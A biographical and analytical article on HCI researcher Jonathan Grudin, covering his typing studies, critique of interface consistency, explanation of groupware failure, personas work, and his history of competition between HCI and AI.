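# Jonathan Grudin: his career in human-computer interaction and his histories of the field

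## From mathematics and psychology to industry, 1972 to 1989

Jonathan Grudin (born 1949) is an American researcher who studies how people use computers, especially in groups. He trained in mathematics and then in cognitive psychology, wrote software in industry, taught at the University of California, Irvine, and worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2022. People read him mainly for his explanation of why software for groups so often fails and for a history in which artificial intelligence and the study of computer users compete for the same money and people. In 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main US society of computer scientists, made him a Fellow. In *Grudin Joins Ranks of ACM Fellows*, Knies quotes Grudin's explanation of why the work succeeded. Grudin said that "supporting groups is trickier than people expect" and that his love of programming and training in psychology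 suited him to it.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. In *A Moving Target*, Grudin (2012) defines it broadly to include research from human factors, information systems, computer science, and library and information science. He uses CHI for the narrower community around ACM's main conference on the subject. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how groups work through computers. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall after predictions fail. According to *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009), one began in the mid-1970s and lasted almost a decade. Several influential HCI laboratories formed during it, including two where Grudin trained, at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and at a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge, England.

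### Programming, and the timing of keystrokes

Grudin began programming in high school, on a small computer he could use at weekends. On his website, he recalls writing programs to generate twin primes, deal random bridge hands, and compile statistics for a survey of his fellow students. The survey results looked official and annoyed the school's administration, which banned student surveys. He considers this a lesson in the unintended consequences of technology.

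Grudin took a BA in mathematics and physics in 1972 at Reed College, which did not teach computer science. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Grudin, who would later write about failed AI forecasts, read the article and believed it. He reasoned that if machines were about to do all the useful work, people should do what they enjoyed, so he moved from physics towards mathematics and from politics towards literature. He took a master's degree in mathematics at Purdue in 1973.

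His first job was as a programmer at Wang Laboratories, then a small electronics company, in 1974 and 1975. He never saw the computer that ran his programs. He drew flowcharts on paper and wrote code on sheets, which a secretary sent out for punching. A van then took the cards 20 miles to a computer centre. The printout came back that day or the next and might report only an error in line 20. In 1975 Wang acquired a few teletype terminals, and some of the programmers, including Grudin, chose to give up paper and work on the machine directly. Grudin treats this as an example of discretionary use (using a computer by choice rather than because a job requires it), an idea that became central to his histories.

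He had meant to work only to pay for travel, but he also began reading psychology and anthropology. From 1976 to 1979 he held research posts in psychology and AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT. He completed a PhD in cognitive psychology at UCSD in 1981, with Donald Norman as his adviser. His thesis, *The Organization of Serial Order in Typing*, dealt with how skilled typists produce letters in the right order and why they sometimes reverse two. It also showed that the time between two keystrokes depends partly on how common the letter pair is. Typing was a group project at UCSD. *Studies of Typing from the LNR Typing Research Group*, by Gentner, Grudin and colleagues, covered errors, hand movements and differences in skill, and included a computer simulation.

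*Central Control of Timing in Skilled Typing* (Grudin, 1982) gives the best view of what this research involved. It compares three explanations of a typist's rhythm. The simplest is that an internal metronome sets off each keystroke. The second, which David Rumelhart and Norman had proposed, is a model with no clock. In their simulation, all the letters of a word become active at once, and each letter suppresses the ones after it until the typist has struck it. The rhythm results from how long the fingers take to get into place. The third explanation is that the mind produces a timing pattern for a short sequence of letters and the fingers follow it.

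Five professional typists copied six magazine articles, about 50,000 characters, while a microcomputer recorded the time of every keypress. The timings fit the metronome explanation poorly. One typist averaged 184 milliseconds per keystroke but typed "the" and the space after it at median intervals of 124, 134, 119 and 171 milliseconds. Grudin looked at the typists' 116 transpositions, errors such as "aslo" for "also", to choose between the other two explanations.

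Grudin found 74 cases in which a typist had typed the same word both correctly and with two letters reversed. Once he set aside long hesitations, the median difference in timing at the second reversed position was zero. The "l" in "aslo" came when the "s" in "also" would normally have come. Keystroke times in the errors correlated with the times for the same positions in the correct words, but not with the times for the same letters. These results counted against the obvious explanation that one finger came in late and the next one early, because the two letters would then have landed almost together. Grudin concluded that the signal to strike is not specific to a finger, and that whichever key the typist has prepared gets struck.

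This was a problem for his adviser's model, whose simulated reversals often had gaps of under 50 milliseconds, shorter than any the typists produced at that point in the word. Grudin suggested fixing this by letting the model treat pairs of letters as units. The evidence was fairly thin for a general theory of motor control, since some typists made so few errors that he had to pool their data for the correlations.

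The report's finding that the keyboard's layout caused some typing mistakes foreshadows his later work on design. A typist who typed "the" 403 times never reversed its letters, but the same typist turned "The" into "Teh" 3 times in 50. Grudin attributed this to the shift key, because reaching for it drew the right hand away from the "h" while the left hand stayed ready over the "e". He checked other reversals in words that followed a reach for the shift, backspace or carriage return key. In 15 cases the delayed letter belonged to the hand that had moved, and in 2 to the other hand.

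### Cambridge and the study with MacLean

Grudin went to the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge in 1981 for a postdoctoral fellowship in neuropsychology. There he found and joined one of the first HCI research groups. Most computers still took typed commands, and he worked on how to name and abbreviate those commands.

His first HCI publication came out of a small study with Allan MacLean, a colleague there. *Adapting A Psychophysical Method To Measure Performance And Preference Tradeoffs* (Grudin and MacLean, 1984) borrowed an experimental design from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensation depends on a physical stimulus. Grudin credits the method to the physiological psychologist Tony Deutsch. The experimenter varies the conditions of use and measures how well people perform with each alternative design and which one they prefer.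 Each participant works under all of the conditions, so the experimenter can compare results within each person and see individual differences that a group average would hide.

People sometimes chose the slower interface, for aesthetic or other reasons, even when they already knew the more efficient one, so unfamiliarity with the faster design does not explain those choices. The finding shows that such choices happen, but not how common they are or how much speed people in general will give up for a design they like.

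Even in that modest form, the finding was unwelcome to a senior colleague, who used cognitive models to make expert users more efficient and asked Grudin and MacLean not to publish it. Maximising speed makes sense when an employer picks the system a clerk will use. But people who can choose between products may choose the slower one, and then the company that designed the faster one gains nothing from the time it saves per keystroke. Grudin and MacLean published anyway. The following year, MacLean returned to the question with Barnard and Wilson in *A comparison between performance and preference trade-offs in a data entry task* (1985).

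### Wang again, then an AI consortium

In 1983 Grudin returned to Wang, now as a software engineer, and stayed until 1986. Graphical user interfaces, which used windows and icons in place of typed commands, reached the market in these years, and Grudin worked on an early industry project to build one. He was also asked to work on applications to support groups, a request he calls more fateful. These applications proved much harder to get right than tools for one person, and his 1988 paper on why such software fails draws on that experience. The work also left him wanting to change how companies developed interactive software.

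In 1986 he moved to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industry research consortium in Austin, Texas, where he was a team leader until 1989. MCC was an American response to competition from Japan, whose manufacturers were already doing very well when its government launched the Fifth Generation project, a national AI effort, in 1981. According to Grudin, the US Congress amended antitrust law to permit the founding of MCC in 1982.

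MCC, an AI consortium, hired many HCI researchers, who studied subjects such as screen layouts and command names. Grudin was among those hired for projects in LISP, the programming language that most Western AI researchers used. MCC hired them partly because the AI boom of the 1980s paid for a great deal of research in neighbouring fields, and partly because the programs AI researchers hoped to build would need a new kind of interface that could advise users and handle ordinary language.

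The laboratory's main project, the Human Interface Tool Suite (HITS), was an attempt to supply them. Rosenstein and Weitzman (1989), in *The HITS Icon Editor*, describe a set of design tools that drew on a shared store of knowledge about interfaces. The tools were meant to let a designer build an interface without writing code. With the Icon Editor, for example, a designer could make a bar gauge by placing a shape on the screen, marking its size as changeable, giving the icon an attribute called "value", and specifying how the value controlled the size. The icon could then display a quantity in a running program. Icons could also let users change a quantity, for example by moving the needle of a dial with the mouse. A companion tool, Designer, was meant to analyse the resulting screens and recommend alternatives.

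Grudin reports that MCC turned down some HCI proposals because they did not promise a roughly tenfold increase in productivity. Douglas Lenat's CYC project, also at MCC, was promising a machine that would educate itself within ten years. Most HCI work could not promise gains that large, because a better command name or menu saves only a little time and prevents a few errors. Grudin's account is a single parenthetical sentence that names no projects, and he wrote it twenty years later as a member of the field that lost out. He himself warns that people who write the history of events they lived through bring "rich insights and questionable objectivity".

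### The case against consistency

At MCC Grudin also wrote his best-known argument about designing interfaces for individuals. Designers often followed the rule that interfaces should be consistent, with the same kind of thing looking and behaving the same way everywhere. Grudin thought this was a poor principle. He circulated his argument as an MCC technical report early in 1989, and *Communications of the ACM* published it for a wider readership that October. Norman (1989) included a summary in Grudin's own words in *consistency*, a message to an online discussion group.

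A designer who wants to be consistent has to decide what to be consistent with. Suppose a program has two dozen commands that each need an abbreviation. The designer could truncate every name, drop the vowels, or use a single letter for each, even if the word doesn't begin with that letter. All of these rules are consistent, so consistency isn't enough to choose between them. Which one serves people best depends on what they are doing with the commands.

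In other cases consistency does harm. A proposal for an international standard would have put the arithmetic keys of a numeric keypad along the top row, in the order people learn the operations (plus, minus, times, divide). But the keys people press most on such a keypad are generally zero, Enter and plus. The proposed row put plus as far as possible from the other two, which meant slower entry and more errors. The usual layout, with plus directly above Enter, is better because it suits the hand and the task of entering data. Grudin knew this subject from his doctorate, in which he timed finger movements, and the abbreviations example came from his work in Cambridge.

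Grudin's third complaint came from watching developers. They tend to model the interface on the program's internal structure, so it is consistent with the code but conflicts with how users see their work. He observed that careless inconsistencies are easy to fix because everyone sees the problem once it is mentioned. Persuading engineers to depart from the structure of their own software is much harder, and he considered it a large part of a good consultant's job. He concluded that no program for checking or generating consistency could find a good design, and that designers had to study the users and their work rather than rely on "be consistent", a rule of thumb for people who knew little about either.

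That conclusion was in tension with the laboratory's own plans. Rosenstein and Weitzman suggested that a company could adapt one of the HITS tools to enforce its house style across a whole product line. The two positions are compatible if someone has first studied the users and chosen the style to suit them, but a tool that enforces a style cannot check whether anyone has done this.

The keypad shows that consistency can conflict with something more important, but not that consistency has no value of its own. People carry habits from one program to the next, and a designer who breaks a habit makes things harder for them, even when the new arrangement is better for the task. Norman, who recommended the paper highly and regretted its "controversial hearing" at a recent workshop, took roughly this middle view that consistency is one design rule among several and should sometimes give way to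 a stronger one. Grudin went further and denied that formal properties of an interface could lead anyone to a good design. He returned to the subject in 1992, after what he considered a misleading description of his case, and Wiecha (1992) replied in *ITS and User Interface Consistency*.

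## Why software for groups fails, and research at Irvine and Microsoft

In 1988, while still at MCC, Grudin presented his best-known paper, *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, at ACM's conference on CSCW. Companies had spent years and large sums on groupware (software that several people use together), but very little of it had caught on apart from email. Grudin (1988) attributed this to three problems. Applications often require extra work from people who gain nothing from them. The managers who decide what to build don't foresee this because they picture people like themselves using the product. And when a product fails, it is very hard to find out why, so other companies make the same mistake.

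### Who does the work and who gets the benefit

His main example is automatic meeting scheduling. Someone gives the program a list of people to invite, and it checks their electronic calendars, finds a time when all of them are free and notifies them. This works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar. Grudin relied on studies by Susan Ehrlich, who had found that managers kept one, usually with a secretary's help, but most other staff did not. The program treats an empty calendar as a free week, so it books meetings that conflict with people's real commitments. Even meetings among managers were a problem, since a manager's free time is "never really free" and a sensible colleague would ask the secretary anyway.

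As an invented example, suppose the scheduler saves a manager 60 minutes a week, and nine staff each spend 5 minutes a day, five days a week, keeping their calendars up to date. The staff spend 225 minutes a week in total, so the group loses 165 minutes. Because the staff get nothing in return, they soon stop, and the manager's saving disappears. Cutting the work to one minute a day each would reduce their total to 45 minutes and leave the group 15 minutes ahead, but the staff would still have little reason to do it because they would gain nothing.

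An application can be in a manager's interest and still go unused because it isn't in the interest of the people who have to keep it going. Other researchers came to call this the Grudin paradox. Grudin saw that comparing the total time spent and saved doesn't settle whether an application is worth having. If everyone in a group gives up an hour a week to save one person an hour, it may matter whether that person is the vice president of research and development. Grudin left that question open.

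Management could order people to keep calendars. Companies take such measures when they install an expensive system, rewriting job descriptions, retraining people and hiring staff to enter data, but Grudin thought no company would do this for a calendar feature. He answered "Unfortunately, probably not" to the question of whether such an application could succeed if people were free to ignore it.

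Managers approved these products because their intuition came from word processors and spreadsheets. A manager with good judgement can try a word processor and tell whether people will like it, but the same manager looking at project management software correctly sees that it would help a manager and overlooks the people who will have to type in the information. At one company, an employee who reported a priority problem began to get automatic requests for progress reports for the chief executive, so people stopped reporting problems. When the system alerted an administrator that nobody was using it, the employees wrote programs that periodically opened their files and changed the dates.

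Software for groups is hard to evaluate because a group takes days or weeks to show how it will use something, and the outcome depends on rank, motives and office politics, which a laboratory can't reproduce. By contrast, a psychologist can watch one person use a spreadsheet for an hour and see much of what matters. The specialists at software companies had mostly trained in perception, cognition and motor skills, as Grudin had, and few were anthropologists or social psychologists.

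Digitised voice fits the argument best of the other cases in the paper. Speaking is quicker than typing, but a listener can't skim a recording and has to type out any changes it suggests to a document. The speaker therefore gets nearly all the benefits, while nearly all the drawbacks fall on the listener. Databases that accept questions in ordinary English fit less well. About 1,000 developers and hundreds of millions of dollars had gone into them, but none of the ventures had made a profit by 1985. Grudin suggested that they appealed to managers, who imagined themselves as occasional users, while frequent users would have to type more. But he also listed technical failings, which could explain the poor sales without a theory of incentives. For example, a program might include the Secretary-General's salary when working out the average secretary's salary at the United Nations.

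Grudin chose cases in which the software had already disappointed, and he knew some of the details only from conversations. The cases make the mechanism believable, but they can't show how often it causes a product to fail or how many products survive it.

### Aarhus, Irvine and the eight challenges

From 1989 to 1991 Grudin was a visiting professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, where researchers worked alongside employees for long periods to design systems with them. He had already pointed to this approach in the 1988 paper. In 1992 he became a professor of information and computer science at the University of California, Irvine, where he stayed until 1998. His doctoral students included Rebecca Grinter and Leysia Palen. He also held visiting posts at Keio University in Japan (1995) and the University of Oslo (1997).

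At Irvine he expanded the 1988 argument into advice for developers. Grudin, in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994), listed eight challenges:

1. Some people have to do extra work for an application while others get most of the benefit.
2. Most groupware is of little use until a large share of the group has taken it up, and early users may give up before then.
3. Software can offend against unspoken customs, as when one scheduler required people to rank their meetings and they didn't want to admit publicly that some had low priority.
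4. Groups improvise all the time, so a program that enforces the official procedure gets in their way.
5. People use group features less often than the features they need for their own work, so designers have to keep them unobtrusive but easy to find.
6. Evaluating groupware takes longer than evaluating a program for one person, and the results are less precise.
7. Managers and developers have poor intuition about products that many kinds of people must use together.
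8. Developers used to selling software off the shelf have to help customers introduce it, because a careless introduction can ruin a good product.

Numbers 1, 6 and 7 come from the 1988 paper. The second challenge can make a product fail even when everyone shares the work and benefits equally. Lynne Markus and Terry Connolly showed this in 1990 with a model based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. As long as somebody updates a shared database, each member does best by reading it and adding nothing. If everyone does this, the database goes out of date.

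The eighth challenge came partly from Grudin's discussions with colleagues at Aarhus, which had shown him how much depends on whether a company writes software for sale or for its own staff. A word processor can be a great success if one customer in five likes it, but a program for teams of five nurses is a disaster if it appeals to only one nurse in five. A developer who never visits the hospital may not learn why the program failed.

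In another case, testers looked for interface faults in a program for writing papers together by trying it on more than ten people from one research laboratory, but these people didn't want the program. Although the laboratory produced many joint papers, months later nobody there used the program outside the experiment. Some had the wrong type of computer, and others wouldn't give up their favourite word processor.

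Email had escaped most of these problems. The sender, who wants something, does the typing, and the recipient can easily read the message at any time. Some managers did lose by it, because subordinates could now write to people two levels up, and in one study 7% of messages skipped a level in this way. Email spread anyway. The first challenge, an uneven split of burdens and benefits, is therefore a risk that a product can survive, particularly when the large number of ordinary users benefit.

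### When shared calendars caught on

By the mid-1990s, engineers at some companies were keeping electronic calendars after all, so the argument could be tested on its own example. Palen spent three months as an intern at Microsoft, where she used the company's calendar program and interviewed five people about scheduling. Twelve interviews followed at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker in California. The researchers then emailed a survey to about 3,000 people at each company, and roughly 30% replied at Microsoft and 50% at Sun. Grudin and Palen (1995) first described the research, and *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (Palen and Grudin, 2003) gives a fuller account.

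They conservatively estimated that at least 75% of employees at both companies used the calendars. Senior management had made the software available but had not ordered anyone to use it.

Large companies in the 1980s had run a mixture of mainframes, minicomputers and small clusters of PCs, so a scheduling program often couldn't reach everyone it needed to. Ten years later, Microsoft and Sun had company-wide networks. Their calendar programs also had features that were useful even if nobody else took part. Automatic reminders appealed most to the sort of employee who had ignored electronic calendars before: 93% of Microsoft's developers considered them important, against 60% of its administrative assistants. Calendar invitations arrived by email, so people who didn't use the program kept seeing that others did. At Microsoft, 74% of respondents said these messages had influenced their decision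 to start using it.

More respondents felt pressure to use the calendar from colleagues than from management. At Microsoft, 70% named colleagues as a source of pressure and 25% named management. At Sun, the figures were 51% and 29%. In many groups, developers started using the calendar first, then pressed their peers and finally their managers to use it, the reverse of the order when a company imposes a large system.

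Grudin had been wrong to doubt that such software could spread without orders from management. But he had also written in 1988 that the best remedy was to give everyone a direct benefit, and reminders gave developers one. The calendars spread once the people doing the extra work also benefited, as one would expect from his explanation of the earlier failure.

The study can't show how much the reminders contributed, because networks, features and email habits all changed in the same decade. Palen and Grudin also chose these two companies because they had heard that the calendars were popular there, and both companies had developed the software themselves. Peer pressure fits the original argument less well, because someone who keeps a calendar to avoid annoying colleagues is avoiding a penalty from them, and in 1988 Grudin had mainly considered penalties from management.

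The automatic scheduler never really caught on. People looked at each other's calendars and chose a time themselves, and they let the program choose only for very large meetings. By default, Sun's program showed everyone the full contents of a calendar, while Microsoft's showed only when a person was busy, and more than 80% of users at each company kept the default. Sun's employees therefore used calendars for much more than meetings, for example to work out where a colleague was and whether they could interrupt.

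In *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, Duckert and Bjørn compared the 1994 article's list with office work they observed at two companies in 2023. They note that the article was a reflective essay with no new data. They found that the first challenge persists in meetings where some people are in the room and others are at home. After one meeting full of sound problems, a project manager began setting aside an extra 15 minutes before meetings to test the equipment and bringing a spare speaker, microphone and camera. This is a looser version of the original problem, since the project manager also benefits when the whole team can hear.

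The second challenge had changed more. Nobody at either company refused to use the software, but some people didn't have access to it. Outside consultants sent one team photos of a schedule that the team couldn't open, and two teams planned the same job for different dates.

### Monitors and personas at Microsoft

Grudin joined Microsoft in 1998 and worked there until he retired in December 2022. In 1999 he also became an affiliate professor at what is now the University of Washington's Information School. His first project at Microsoft was on distance-learning tools, and from 2012 he worked on technology in schools. Grudin (2001), in *Emerging Norms*, extended the 1988 contrast between managers and their staff, arguing that widely used applications have at least three patterns of use, one each for individual contributors, managers and executives.

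Grudin published his study of multiple monitors at the CHI conference in 2001. *Partitioning Digital Worlds* (Grudin, 2000), an earlier report on the same research, covers 18 people, most of whom had two or three monitors on one computer. Nine worked at Microsoft. The others included an emergency call operator and four designers who used computer-aided design (CAD) software. Grudin interviewed nearly all of them at their desks and asked them to explain the windows they had open.

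People with two monitors rarely stretched a window across both. Even the CAD designers, whose drawings could have filled both screens, usually kept the drawing on one and put toolbars, email and messages on the other. One developer left a list of email folders on the second screen and glanced at the number of unread messages in each, stopping work only when a folder became unusually busy. Two people kept a palmtop computer beside the main monitor to show a calendar or email. It gave them a fixed place to look, though it added almost no space and held nothing that the main computer didn't.

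Grudin compared this to a house, where a second bedroom is useful in ways that one bedroom of twice the size is not. He thought software should take advantage of the division, or at least remember where people had put things. Several participants regularly had to drag their toolbars and windows back into place. PowerPoint could already show a slide show on one monitor while the user edited on the other, but only if they edited on the secondary monitor. Most people edited on the primary one and never discovered the feature.

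All 18 had already chosen to work this way, and seven came from a mailing list for people interested in multiple monitors, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much other people would benefit. Grudin didn't measure their speed, and he suspected that the gain in efficiency would be hard to measure, even though people were delighted to be rid of a few keystrokes.

His work on personas addressed the problem of managers and developers designing for themselves. A persona is an invented user with a name, a job, habits and goals, whom a design team keeps in mind while it works. The software designer Alan Cooper popularised the technique in a 1999 book. Pruitt and Grudin (2003), in *Personas*, described how Microsoft used it on two products. For MSN Explorer, a web browser, two people created four personas from existing research in about two months in 2000. They finished after the team had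 settled the basic design. For Windows, 22 people created six personas in about three months in 2001. They cut findings out of research reports, grouped related ones on a wall and used them to write the personas' stories. Footnotes linked each persona's traits to the evidence, and the team later visited real users who resembled the personas to check the details.

The team also used personas to rank features. It scored each feature from −1 (harms or annoys the persona) to 2 (the persona loves it) and weighted the scores by each persona's share of the market. In the paper's example, three personas stand for 50%, 35% and 15% of the market. A feature that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 150 points, and one that scores −1, 1 and 0 gets −15 and should probably be dropped.

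This makes a team consider people unlike itself, but the total can hide the problem Grudin described in 1988. Suppose a meeting scheduler scores 2 with a manager who represents half the market and −1 with the other two personas. It gets 50 points and looks worth building, but it will fail if the other half of the market won't keep their calendars. Pruitt and Grudin warned teams to treat the table as a guide and make exceptions.

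They attributed the appeal of personas to people's everyday skill at predicting what someone they know will do. A developer who hears that 20% of target users have bought a mobile phone may not know what to do with the figure, but if Alan, a familiar persona, has bought one, the developer can start to imagine what he will do with it. *Personas, Participatory Design and Product Development*, which Grudin wrote with Pruitt in 2002, connects the technique to the kind of design he had seen at Aarhus, where a team could work directly with its future users, something a company with millions of customers can't do.

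The evidence that personas improve products is weak. Pruitt and Grudin made no formal measurements and reported only that teams liked the personas and used them widely. They also worried about "persona mania", in which invented users replace research on real ones.

### Publishing and honours

Grudin edited *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, ACM's journal for the field, from 1997 to 2003, and later wrote a series of essays on how computer scientists publish. Researchers in most sciences send their important work to journals, but computer scientists send much of theirs to conferences that reject most submissions, often after a single round of review. On his website Grudin describes conferences as "invading the ecological niche of journals". He notes that before digital libraries, authors often published a conference paper again in a journal, as he did with the 1988 paper a year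 later. He, Gloria Mark and John Riedl introduced a revision cycle when they chaired the programme of the 2012 CSCW conference, so that authors could improve a paper before the final decision, as they would for a journal. He has also complained that work on failed technologies is difficult to publish. This was part of his explanation in 1988 too, since developers can't learn from failures they never hear about.

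In 2004 ACM's special interest group on HCI elected Grudin to the CHI Academy, which honours substantial contributions to the field. At that year's CSCW conference, Daniel Horn, Thomas Finholt and three colleagues presented *Six Degrees of Jonathan Grudin*, a social network analysis of CSCW research with Grudin as its reference point. It introduced the "Grudin number", the number of steps of collaboration between another researcher and Grudin. People who have written a paper with Grudin have the number 1, and their co-authors who haven't written with him have 2. ACM made him a Fellow in 2012 for his contributions to HCI, especially to CSCW. In 2014 the CSCW conference gave him its first Lasting Impact Award for his work on why software for groups fails.

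## His history of HCI and its rivalry with AI

Grudin became interested in history because he felt he was "being swept along by invisible forces" in his own career. He first tried to identify them in *The Computer Reaches Out*, a paper for the 1990 CHI conference about how computers were spreading into the world and changing it in ways their developers hadn't foreseen. The same year, a talk he gave at a management school in Los Angeles ended badly. He recalls that the head of department asked a question that seemed meaningless, rephrased it after he answered cautiously, and gave up after a second cautious answer.

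Grudin later worked out that he and his host had meant different things by "user". To Grudin, a user was someone sitting at a computer. His host worked in management information systems, which studies how organisations run their computing. In that field, a user could be a manager who decided what a database should contain and read the printed reports without touching the machine.

Fifteen years later, in *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction*, Grudin (2005) asked why researchers who all said they worked on HCI had remained in separate fields. He traced three traditions, concerned with operating computers, managing information systems, and discretionary use. A shorter version in ACM's magazine *Interactions* in January 2006 led to a regular history column, which he edited until 2013 and sometimes wrote himself. In one column he asked how the huge minicomputer industry had disappeared,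 and in another, in September 2006, he discussed the separation of AI and HCI. He added library and information science to his history in 2011. His 2012 handbook chapter covered all four fields, and he rewrote and extended it as a short book, *From Tool to Partner* (2017).

### Using a computer by choice

The main idea in these histories is discretionary use, in which people can choose whether to use a system. An airline's reservation clerk has to use the booking system, but a traveller booking a flight doesn't. Most office work falls in between, since employees ignore some instructions, avoid some features and press for changes. Grudin arrived at the idea while trying to understand the gap between CHI and human factors, the older discipline that fits equipment to the people who operate it.

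Human factors developed around assembly lines and aircraft, where workers and pilots used the equipment their employers gave them and got training if they needed it. Its later customers included governments, the military and telephone companies. When thousands of operators repeat the same transaction all day, saving a few seconds can justify a formal experiment. Researchers in CHI built models that predicted an expert's speed keystroke by keystroke, but the models were most useful for jobs such as telephone operator.

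CHI researchers mostly studied people who could choose not to use a system, so first impressions mattered a great deal. Watching a handful of people try a design was often enough to find the problems that would put customers off. Airlines and banks depended on databases, yet Grudin counted only three CHI studies of database use in a decade, all about novices or casual users. The field of management information systems developed differently because its researchers looked at computing from the manager's point of view. Its best-known model of why people use a system is about "acceptance", a word that CHI researchers didn't use because, in their view, people accept a product only when they have no choice and otherwise adopt it.

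The distinction also helps explain why CHI kept changing its subject. Word processing and email were optional at first, then became job requirements, and CHI researchers moved on to whatever people were newly choosing to use. Grudin also points to publishing habits, which divided the fields because CHI researchers relied on selective conferences and rarely looked for good work in the other fields' journals.

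Whether people could choose their software mattered for AI products too. Intellect was a 1980s program that answered database questions in ordinary English. Its main customer was the government, where people often had to use what they were given. Military officers liked the idea of software that understood language until they had to use it themselves. The AI researcher Kenneth Forbus reported in 2003 that they flatly refused any system that required speech recognition.

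### Why the two fields stayed apart

Grudin had worked alongside AI researchers for most of his career and was puzzled that HCI and AI had so little contact. Both fields study computing and intelligent behaviour, and both claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founders. In a 2009 article for *AI Magazine*, he explains this first by their different goals. AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence, whereas CHI researchers wanted to improve applications that were about to reach a wide public.

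Other differences followed from these goals. Governments paid for most AI research and could wait a long time for results, though not indefinitely. CHI drew many of its people and problems from companies that needed results they could use in their next product. AI also required the most powerful machines available. As hardware improved, AI researchers paid less for the same high level of computing power, while HCI researchers got more power at the same low price.

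AI and HCI researchers also had different ideas about intelligence. Many of AI's founders were mathematicians, and Grudin thinks they equated intelligence with applying clear rules to well-defined objects, as in chess or theorem proving. HCI researchers believed that nobody could design a complicated interface from formal rules, which was also the basis of Grudin's case against consistency. In 1970 Nicholas Negroponte of MIT observed that applying a rule without understanding the situation is risky, and concluded that machines would have to understand the situation themselves. Grudin agrees about the risk but thinks a person who understands the situation can guide the machine instead.

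Someone who expected intelligent machines within a few years had little reason to care about menus and command names, because the machines would solve any remaining interface problems. In the 1980s, AI researchers and journalists regularly announced that people would soon communicate with computers mainly by speech and ordinary language. This implied that most HCI research was pointless, which strained relations between the fields.

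Grudin concludes that HCI and AI competed for money, students and attention: "When AI was ascendant, HCI languished; during AI 'winters,' HCI thrived."

| Period | AI | HCI |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1960 | A short lull after early programs disappoint | Ivan Sutherland creates Sketchpad, with the first graphical user interface |
| Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | Boom | Slow progress, notably in the psychology of programming |
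| Mid-1970s to early 1980s | Winter | Influential laboratories form at companies and universities |
| 1980s | Boom | ACM's HCI group (SIGCHI) forms in 1982; the Macintosh succeeds in 1985 |
| 1990s | Winter | Many computer science departments hire HCI faculty and teach the subject |
| 2000s | Gradual recovery | AI techniques begin to enter ordinary HCI research |

In the 1960s, AI funding came mainly from ARPA, the US defence research agency later called DARPA. An MIT project that included AI received $14 million (in 2009 dollars) in 1963 and more than $20 million a year by the end of the decade. The boom of the 1980s was much larger. By one estimate, 150 US companies invested about $2 billion in AI in 1985, and DARPA's programme reached $400 million a year in 1988. The programme promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle-management system. It had delivered none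 of them by the end of the decade, and DARPA cut the funding.

Attendance at the conference of AAAI, the main US society for AI, shows how sharply interest fell. Between 4,000 and 5,000 people attended each year from 1986 to 1988. The number dropped below 3,000 in 1990 and below 2,000 in 1991, and by 2009 it was just under 1,000.

### The price of exaggerated forecasts

Prominent AI researchers sometimes defended bold predictions because they attracted students and funding. Grudin thought the predictions also did harm. Researchers in neighbouring fields saw them as unfair competition, and sponsors might withdraw if they waited too long for results. Even real achievements seemed minor compared with the promise of a machine that would solve the world's problems.

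His handbook chapter compares forecast and actual sales of speech and language products. In 1985 the research firm Ovum forecast sales of $750 million by 1990 and $2.75 billion by 1995. Sales in 1991 were under $90 million. Ovum then predicted $3.6 billion for 2000.

It is less clear that exaggeration caused the cuts of the 1970s. Grudin attributes them to disappointment. Britain withdrew nearly all its funding after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, and ARPA ended its large speech programme in 1975. The historian Thomas Haigh gives other causes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023). British officials commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress was worried about military influence over universities. In 1973 it barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, which would have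 hurt AI even if its researchers had not exaggerated.

The collapse at the end of the 1980s fits Grudin's view better. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh quotes the Yale researcher Drew McDermott, who warned in 1984, at the height of the boom, that excessive expectations would end in disaster. But running costs mattered as well as unmet expectations. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and then had to hire new specialists to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its own expert systems.

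### Competition or coincidence?

The 1980s fit the idea of a rivalry worst. HCI grew quickly during the largest AI boom Grudin describes. More than 1,000 people came to the first CHI conference in 1983, and the Macintosh brought computer scientists into a community that psychologists had dominated. AI money paid for some of the growth, as it did at MCC, so "languished" is too strong. In the summary of his article, Grudin says more cautiously that HCI moved more slowly when AI was in favour. That may be true, but it is hard to test without knowing how fast HCI would otherwise have grown.

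Grudin does give a few cases in which resources shifted between AI and HCI. In 1960, as enthusiasm for AI faded, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for two very expensive computers, and Sutherland, then a graduate student, got access to them and built Sketchpad. In the 1980s a leading HCI journal moved so far towards AI that it created a separate journal for the overflow, which it reabsorbed in 1996. In another case, MCC rejected HCI proposals that promised too little.

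Grudin's most detailed example of money moving certainly shows competition between HCI and AI, but HCI researchers lost money during an AI winter, when the seasonal pattern suggests they should have gained it. After DARPA cut its support, AI researchers turned to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of civilian research. NSF redirected much of the budget of its Human Interaction Program to AI topics, and one programme manager told Grudin that his proudest achievement was doubling the money for natural language research. Another manager quietly gave AI researchers a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems, to the dismay of a superior who found out.

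It is also hard to see how the money governments saved by cutting AI could have built most of the laboratories of the late 1970s. Besides the two where he trained, Grudin lists Xerox PARC, IBM, Digital and Bell Labs, which all belonged to companies. The Cambridge group was part of a public research council but drew funding from IBM and British Telecom.

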